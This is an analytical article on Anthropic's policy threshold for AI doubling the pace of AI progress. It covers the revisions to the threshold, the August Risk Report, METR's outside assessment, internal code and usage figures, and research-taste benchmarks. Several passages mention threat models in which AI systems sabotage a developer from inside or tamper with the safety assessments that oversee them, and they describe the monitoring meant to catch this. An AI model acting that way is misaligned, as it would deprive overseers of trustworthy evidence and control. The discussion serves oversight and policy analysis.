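To meet the threshold, the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities", meaning what AI can do overall and not just at one task, has to double. Anthropic does not name a test or index for this in the policy. Its illustration uses effective scaleup, which measures a model's inputs, and a model with 81 times the inputs is not 81 times as capable on any obvious scale. Cotra reports that METR's published measurement used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A different index could lead to a different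 conclusion about whether the rate has doubled, especially if the result is close to two.

The words "or expect" allowed Anthropic to announce in November that it had met the threshold without a measured doubling. Zinner gives a good reason for including them, which is that waiting for test results would delay a safety decision until it was too late. But Anthropic does not specify how far ahead it may look or how confident it has to be. Read literally, the threshold could cover a doubling expected next month or one expected in three years.

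### A worked example

In Anthropic's illustration, half of baseline progress comes from more compute and half from better algorithms. If baseline progress is *g* a year, a year that yields 2*g* could meet the threshold. The table shows several ways to reach 2*g*.

| What changed | Compute | Algorithms | Total | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline year) | 3× | 3× | 9× (*g*) | No |
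| AI did much more of the research | 3× | 27× | 81× (2*g*) | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely |
| Anthropic hired many more researchers | 3× | 27× | 81× (2*g*) | No |
| Anthropic bought much more compute | 27× | 3× | 81× (2*g*) | No |
| Anthropic bought more compute and AI did more of the research | 9× | 9× | 81× (2*g*) | Depends on the reading |

The rows for AI and for hiring have identical numbers. Anthropic would have to find out why its algorithms improved, and measuring the models more carefully would not help much with that.

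In the last row the pace has doubled, but AI supplied only half of the extra progress. On a strict reading this does not meet the threshold, because AI has to double the pace by itself and the year would have brought only 1.5*g* without the extra compute. On a looser reading the overall pace has to double and AI has to be a substantial part of the reason. Anthropic's wording fits the looser reading better, since the doubling only has to be "substantially attributable" to automation. Anthropic gives no minimum share, though half would probably count and a tenth probably would not.

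Whether the mixed year passes also depends on the baseline. A company that had bought all that extra compute would expect to speed up even without AI's help. A ninefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms multiply to a 27-fold gain, or 1.5*g*, and 2*g* is only a third faster than that. If Anthropic included the extra compute in its baseline, the mixed year would fail however much AI had contributed. But that baseline would already exclude the effects of compute and staff, and Anthropic would hardly need a separate condition to rule them out. So Anthropic probably means the baseline to reflect ordinary growth in compute.

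Doubling the pace of progress is also much harder than doubling what researchers get done. In the row where AI did more of the research, algorithms have to improve at three times their usual rate, because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Cotra's estimate is similar, at roughly 2.5 to 3 times. Improving algorithms also takes compute to test ideas, not just researchers' labour. Cotra uses a simple economic model (Cobb-Douglas) in which labour and experimental compute matter about equally. In that model the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times the labour, or perhaps ten after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find.

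By the same arithmetic, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve about 41 percent faster and overall progress would be about 21 percent faster. The doubling would be a big change for the researchers, but the overall speedup would be far below the threshold.

### How Anthropic changed the wording

Anthropic has revised this definition several times since October 2024, when it first added a threshold for AI research.

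| Version | What counted | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Rapid advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address the risks |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating effective scaling | To clarify which thresholds needed stronger safeguards than it had |
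| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the rate expected without significant AI contributions | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Double that rate and double the fastest extended rate observed without such contributions | To exclude progress that is steady or slowing |

The 2025 threshold for entry-level research, which Anthropic called AI R&D-4, was much easier to reach than today's. Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

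Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) rewrote the policy and removed the entry-level threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said in general terms that it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. In 2025 Anthropic had explained that the old threshold, AI R&D-4, was mostly about the danger of AI systems sabotaging the company from the inside. The version 3 policies still address that danger, with a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets.

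Version 3.0 was also ambiguous about what had to accelerate. "Two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" in one year could have meant that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive, which are very different. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies capabilities. Anthropic wrote on its policy page that this did not significantly change the substance, but its changelog lists "some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate, because Anthropic also replaced a historical period that anyone could look up with an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

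The July revision changed how the threshold treats cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose ideas are running out and progress would have fallen to half of *g* without AI, but AI keeps it at *g*. This could have counted under version 3.1, because the pace was double what Anthropic would have expected without AI. It does not count under version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that if other factors kept slowing progress as fast as AI sped it up, progress would probably just continue at the same rate. It wrote that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement".

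Anthropic also changed the condition about the future. Version 3.1 required only that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but under version 3.4 this must seem likely. Both July changes make the threshold harder to meet.

### The August 2026 finding

Anthropic's next Risk Report, the periodic document in which it assesses its models' risks, had a cut-off date one week after the July revision and came out in August. In it, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, which SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic thought AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

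*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was just below the threshold of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which saw the confidential version, calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

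The public statement of "less than two" was therefore accurate as a summary of Anthropic's best guess, but readers of the public report could not tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but disagreed with the company about how firmly it could rule out that the threshold had been crossed.

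The finding also seems slightly inconsistent with the words "or expect". If the pace was almost double in July and still rising, Anthropic had some reason to expect a full doubling soon. It may have doubted that the rise would continue, or that AI had caused enough of it, since it attributed the speed-up in 2025 to other factors. The reason is not clear from the published conclusion.

Anthropic did not slow all of its work in response to its falling confidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had an internal model, apparently more powerful than its best Mythos model at the time, that it did not plan to release. Withholding a model from release does not necessarily slow research, because staff can still use it to build the next one.

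The report covered events up to 15 July, as the July revision allowed a cut-off up to 30 days before publication. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, commented that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees who can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

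### What crossing the threshold triggers

Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. In version 3.4 the company lists what it plans to do at this level regardless of its competitors:

- carry out ambitious and possibly unconventional "moonshot" research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems
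- assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying its internal workings and partly by testing whether the assessments themselves can catch problems
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one independent outside reviewer.

Some of this work began long before the November filing, as Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by 2 April. Crossing the threshold therefore makes an existing programme more urgent, and it is hard to identify a measure that starts on the day of the crossing.

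Anthropic also sets out tougher recommendations for the whole industry. A developer at this level should be able to make a strong argument that nobody could use its models to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state or the access of a malicious employee (including the chief executive). The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence for this, because AI may by then have done much of the research behind the risk assessment and could have tampered with it. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

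A few firmer commitments depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that it concludes has crossed the threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must get a full external review. It must also delay development and deployment in two situations, if it needs the time to make its models safe enough. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will "imminently" develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can argue convincingly that its own models are safe, and Anthropic must then match them.

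To apply these conditions, Anthropic would need to know a lot about its rivals' unreleased models, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It is also unclear how the commitments apply when a company as a whole, rather than a particular model, meets the threshold. The 10 November determination does not make any existing model "highly capable", but a company that expects such a model soon might well "imminently develop" one.

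The 2025 policy was stricter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risks below acceptable levels, whether or not its competitors did the same. A model that crossed AI R&D-4 also required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate ways the model might pursue goals of its own and explaining what Anthropic had done about them. Under those rules, if Anthropic had reached dramatic acceleration without adequate safeguards, it would have had to stop until it had them or change the policy.

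### Whether the definition is too vague or too loose

Cotra read the July definition alongside METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic was telling investors that it might cross it imminently. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but the definition is also loose enough that two people with the same data can disagree about whether it is "plausible" that AI caused a "substantial" part of a doubling.

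Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning difficult to make measurable. It says AI is changing too fast for it to specify the right tests in advance. It gave a similar reason in 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed beforehand because they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. This is partly reasonable, since a fixed test for 2024 models would be useless now, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not name an index, a minimum share for AI or a time limit on "expect", and update them each year.

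The charge that Anthropic loosened the definition rests partly on timing. The company dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after saying that it could barely rule it out, and narrowed the acceleration threshold a week before the cut-off date for a report that found it had not been met. It is natural to suspect that Anthropic changed the thresholds because it was close to meeting them, but there is some evidence against this. The July change follows from the threshold's purpose, which is to identify explosive progress rather than steady progress. Four months later, Anthropic also announced that it had met the narrower definition, which a company trying to avoid the label would not have done.

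A more serious problem is that the definition measures speed, not how much a company depends on AI. If AI did nine-tenths of a company's research but progress stayed at *g* because the remaining problems were so hard, the company would be below both the acceleration threshold and full substitution. Yet its staff might understand very little of how their newest model was developed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised a related objection, that the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The acceleration test covers METR's case but not the slower one, for which Anthropic has to rely on its separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

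Anthropic loosened the consequences more clearly than the definition, and says so openly. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Someone involved in the policy at Anthropic predicted in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the rewrite, that the move away from hard commitments would upset people. The post points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

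That is a fair answer to anyone who says Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it is less reassuring about what will happen now. Under the old text, Anthropic had to change its policy publicly before going ahead without adequate safeguards, whereas now it can usually go ahead without changing the policy. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" a pause even where the policy does not require one.

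## What Anthropic's own figures show about AI doing its research

The acceleration threshold is about how fast AI capabilities improve, which is hard to measure. Most of Anthropic's published figures on AI in its own work cover things that are easier to count, such as code, working hours and use of Claude. They leave little doubt that Claude does a large share of the company's technical work, but it is much less clear how much this has sped up its research.

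### How much of the code Claude writes

According to the amendment, Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) had already reported a figure of 90 percent from the October prospectus. In its June report, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put the share at more than 80 percent in May, up from the low single digits before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

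Some of the apparent rise since May may come from a change in what Anthropic counted. The June figure covered lines of code that Anthropic had merged into production (added to the software it runs) and could trace to Claude. Anthropic thought this figure was conservative, because its tracing has gaps and the untraced lines include files generated by other programs. In the same footnote, it said its leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. If "code contributions" is about as broad a measure as the one behind that estimate, Claude's share may have barely changed over the summer.

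Claude's share of the code is also not enough to work out how much faster engineers are producing it. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now writes 10 and gets the other 90 from Claude, Claude's share is 90 percent but the engineer produces no more than before.

Quality matters too, because bad code creates work later. In June, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code had been worse than people's in late 2025 but had become roughly as good. In October, the company published a study of itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), with more objective evidence. The study found no difference in how often engineers deleted or reversed code by agents and code by people, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). However, engineers can only reverse mistakes they have noticed.

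### Eight times or 45 times as much code

Anthropic's code output per engineer has reportedly passed 45 times its 2024 average, up from 35 times a quarter earlier. In June the company reported a multiple of only eight. A reader comparing the June figure with the latest one might conclude that output rose more than fivefold in a few months.

If the figure of 45 is for the third quarter of 2026, the figures of 35 and 8 are both for the second. Code per engineer cannot have been both 8 and 35 times as high in the same quarter, so Anthropic almost certainly measured two different things.

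| Measure | Compared with | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Lines the typical engineer merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 |
| Code per engineer, as reported in November | 2024 average | over 45 |
| Commits (saved bundles of code changes) per engineer, October study | December 2025 | 5.1 |
| Output as estimated by research staff, March 2026 | The same work without AI | about 4 |

The gap may exist because the earlier figure describes a typical engineer and the newer one an average. If nine engineers out of ten produced 8 times as much as before and the tenth, who ran a large number of agents, produced 278 times as much, the average would be 35. The newer figure may also include scripts and experimental code, which agents can write in bulk and engineers may never merge. The June report came out on 4 June, so its second-quarter figure could not cover the whole quarter, but that is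 unlikely to explain a fourfold gap on its own.

The rise from 35 to 45, about 29 percent in a quarter, is probably more informative than either number alone, because Anthropic presumably measured both the same way.

None of these multiples measures productivity. Anthropic wrote that even the figure of eight was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. The staff estimate comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced on the same projects without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

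Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes, though useful, did not save it four years of work.

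### Claude's hours and Claude's bill

Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew even faster than its code. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, cites the October prospectus as showing that the value of this use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. In April, the monthly value first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares.

Anthropic valued its own use of Claude at list prices, the prices a customer would pay, so it would be wrong to say that the company now spends more on Claude than on people. Neely points out that Anthropic does not charge itself those prices. The German article *KI vor Menschen?* (2026) calls the comparison a calculating trick. The true cost could be far lower, but according to Neely, the prospectus does not give it.

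Usage rose 250-fold over eight months, doubling about once a month. At that pace it would grow eightfold in a quarter, whereas code per engineer grew by 29 percent. Hiring explains little of the difference, because the company only tripled in size over a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the October study. Most of the additional usage must therefore have gone into something other than more code per engineer. Some of it may have gone to experiments, code review and longer reasoning, and some was probably wasted.

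Wilmers and colleagues also measured working hours. By August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. Both ratios exclude agents that run entirely on their own, so total agent hours were higher. But an agent's hour is not equivalent to a researcher's, and a person can start ten agents on a problem that needed only one.

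Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, to find out whether agents raised output. The adopters added much more code afterwards. This is better evidence than a company-wide trend, which could reflect better hiring or a busier year. But the researchers acknowledge that adoption was not random. Engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have started just as they took on a project that needed a lot of code.

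The same study also found that the agents were held back by waiting for people to respond, which took up about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions. (*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says this waiting accounted for 80 percent of the delays, which is a weaker claim.) Managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent of work, and the median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

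In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that human attention is the bottleneck but points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, which it does only if they would be doing worthwhile work.

### From more code to faster research

Writing code is one part of AI research. Researchers also choose a question, design an experiment, wait for it to run, work out what the result means and persuade colleagues to act on it. When one part gets much faster, the others account for most of the remaining time.

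Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the size of this effect. If *p* is the share of the original working time that speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, 50 of them spent on coding. If coding becomes 45 times faster, it takes about one day instead of 50. The other work still takes 50 days, so the whole project takes about 51 days and is about 2.0 times faster overall. The table gives the result for other values.

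| Share of work that speeds up | 8 times faster | 45 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Whether coding became 8 or 45 times faster therefore makes little difference to the overall speed-up. If coding was half the work, going from 8 to 45 only raises the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 2.0, and even instant coding would add almost nothing more. The share of work that speeds up, *p*, matters far more, and none of the figures above gives it. The 90 percent of code that Claude writes can't be used for *p*, because it is a share of today's code rather than of the time people used to spend on all the work.

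A twofold speed-up in this table is also different from the doubling in Anthropic's policy. In Cotra's economic model, even a 4.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

The formula assumes that the rest of the work is unchanged, which is not quite true at Anthropic. Claude also helps with reading, analysis and planning, which would make the real speed-up larger. But some of the remaining work has grown. Anthropic, citing Amdahl's law, wrote in June that human code review had become a new bottleneck as staff produced more code. It has handed part of the reviewing to Claude, and calculated that automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

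The formula also assumes that people do the same project as before, one step after another. Researchers with agents can run several projects at once, so a laboratory may finish more of them each year even if each one takes almost as long. And 45 is probably too high a value for *s*, since an engineer who produces 45 times as many lines does not necessarily finish each task 45 times as fast.

Computing power limits research no matter how fast the code is written. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still takes a week, even if Claude writes the code in a minute. Anthropic's staff already had far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue. The third-quarter spending on expensive short-term compute that Rijo described also suggests that the company was short of chips, though much of that compute presumably served customers.

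AI can loosen this limit a little by using the same chips more efficiently. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warned that a 52-fold speed-up is not realistic for training real models, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Running fewer useless experiments also saves compute, but it requires judgement.

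### Whether models can choose experiments

Judgement was the weakest part of Anthropic's evidence in June. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the person could have done better. In 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

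In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provided a much better test. It measured "experimental research taste", or how well a researcher designs experiments and draws conclusions from them once someone else has chosen the problem. The work was split between two AI agents so that the tested model's coding skill would not affect the result. The tested model could only describe experiments and read the results, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code.

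The eight tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, within five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits. They used the same coding agent but had no AI help in designing experiments. The best expert attempt at each task became the standard for the models.

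The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It was probably better than the best expert on these tasks, but how much better is very uncertain. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

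Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The recent jump is therefore mainly in how quickly models reach a good result. Both trends are possible because scores tend to rise slowly late in a project, when a slightly better choice of experiments can save many hours.

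Models now seem able to speed up some of the work of choosing and interpreting experiments, which the Amdahl calculation leaves unchanged because it assumes that only coding gets faster. A model that gets the same result from less than half the computing time also makes a shortage of chips less of an obstacle.

But the tasks were tidier than real research. Each could be scored quickly and reliably, and none needed more than one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not faced this harder version, so the comparison is unfair to the model, and with only four tasks the fall could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated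 an experiment to check.

However, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so a laboratory could afford to give the model many more tries.

### The case against the June report

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described the mixed reception of *When AI builds itself*. There are reasonable objections to the report, some of which Anthropic raised itself. Most of the company's internal measurements were of code or of tasks with a clear goal, and Claude judged some of the results. People still chose the problems, which may be the most important part of research, and the rapid trends might flatten out.

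Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its warning and urged an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to go public. It had submitted its confidential draft three days earlier. An AI company benefits when investors believe that its AI does most of its engineers' work, so these figures deserve some suspicion.

Some of this is now out of date. In June it was still fair to say that models mostly ran experiments that people had designed. Anthropic's main counterexample was a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap between the two models, against 23 percent for two human researchers, but their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. TasteVal, which comes from outside Anthropic, covers eight tasks and compares models with more experts. The best model it tested designed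 experiments more efficiently than the best expert. The trends also show no sign yet of flattening. Code per engineer was still growing in the autumn, and TasteVal's multiplier had been growing faster since December than in the years before.

The complaint that all the evidence came from Anthropic is also weaker now that METR has examined the company's internal data. The objection to counting code still holds, and it is stronger for a multiple of 45 than for a multiple of eight.

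Originality is harder to settle. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their ideas were, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. They also found none among about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. None of the human experts' submissions met that standard either, which weakens the result as support for the critics. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as the better models' submissions did. Anthropic had argued in June that most progress in AI comes from this kind of incremental work and that field-changing ideas arrive years apart. If so, models could speed up research a great deal without inventing anything.

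The critics' best argument is still about choosing which problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem in advance for every model and expert. They warned that research may speed up less than their trend implies if models are slower to improve at choosing problems.

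## What outside researchers found inside Anthropic

Counts of code and agent hours do not show how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR studied that question for eleven weeks using the company's internal data, and published two reports on 5 November, three days after the amendment. In one, METR assessed Anthropic's pace of progress in October 2026 and how much AI contributed to it. In the other, it reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its August Risk Report, so that review covers the models the company had on 15 July.

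In the review, METR called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Brinsa writes that METR also thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing its speed-up as roughly two rather than less than two.

The assessment is the more important report. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) described this as twice the pace of a year earlier, but METR's baseline is the average pace over those nineteen months.

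### What METR could and could not see

While preparing to go public, Anthropic invited METR in. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined data on headcount, AI use and the models.

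*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented." METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on the compute used for different kinds of training. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company.

Anthropic could still turn down individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the scores Anthropic gave it. If Anthropic had run a benchmark badly, METR might not have noticed.

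METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work. Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units of text by which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models), which it used mostly to analyse the data. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

An evaluator that needs a company's permission for access has a reason not to annoy it. METR's record with Anthropic is fairly reassuring on this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Three months later, Anthropic still gave METR access for the longer study.

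METR also had more control over the text of its November assessment than it did when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before that model's release (METR, 2026). In the Mythos evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. In the November assessment, METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

### How METR estimated the pace

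METR's published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, but an index can track progress for years because researchers can add harder benchmarks to it.

METR could date each model by the day most of Anthropic's employees got access to it, which puts models the company never released on the same timeline as the others. METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, and then rose by 19 points in the following year, the pace would be 1.9 times as fast.

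METR's main analysis did in fact give 1.9. Anthropic therefore made roughly two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year.

Mowshowitz notes that a recent system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The newer models make it harder to believe that Claude Mythos was a single jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could have argued this.

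METR also tried other ways of doing the analysis, and the results vary a lot.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

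The confidence interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it accounts for uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the analysis. The figure of 1.4 falls outside the interval.

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 arises because capability has no natural unit, so any index of it depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. A model that solves a few more of the hardest tasks has improved a great deal if those tasks are much further apart in difficulty than the easy ones, but only a little if they are close together. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the scores do not show which is right.

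Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration probably isn't real. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so including them may distort the comparison. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look bigger.

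Benchmarks are reasonable to use here even though they leave out much of what matters in real work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper comparing AI companies' safety policies, argues that a benchmark for this purpose only has to measure how fast capabilities change, not their absolute level. That works if the abilities the benchmark misses are improving at a similar rate. METR did not assume this, and limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

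METR based its overall judgement of "about twice" partly on evidence it could not publish, and the team was not unanimous. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they do not seem to have set out to find one. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

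METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate subjective and says it carries substantial uncertainty. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2.

METR could confidently rule out one other explanation, that Anthropic had started to scale up its training compute faster. Hiring was harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

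METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought AI had become the main cause. This shift is the hardest part of the argument to check because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it.

Staff also voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls. In October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra thinks this fits surprisingly well with the speed-up of perhaps 10 times needed to double overall progress.

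That agreement means little, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's figure is very uncertain. METR had warned in May that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to surveys like these.

### The reasoning-model explanation

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in a thread of short posts, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. Developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL), a method that rewards a model for good results. Around that time, OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast, and they then kept rising at roughly that rate.

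Anthropic's scores show no speed-up in 2024, but they do show one in late 2025, of about the same size and shape as OpenAI's. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough then. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's may have come from the same improvement in training, a year later. Each company sped up only once, and the best models in the industry are not improving four times as fast as they were before 2024, as they should be if AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first.

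This is the best objection to METR's account that outsiders can make from public data. It fits METR's view that the acceleration began largely for other reasons. It also explains why the pace roughly doubled and then held steady, a pattern that is somewhat hard to reconcile with the view that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development.

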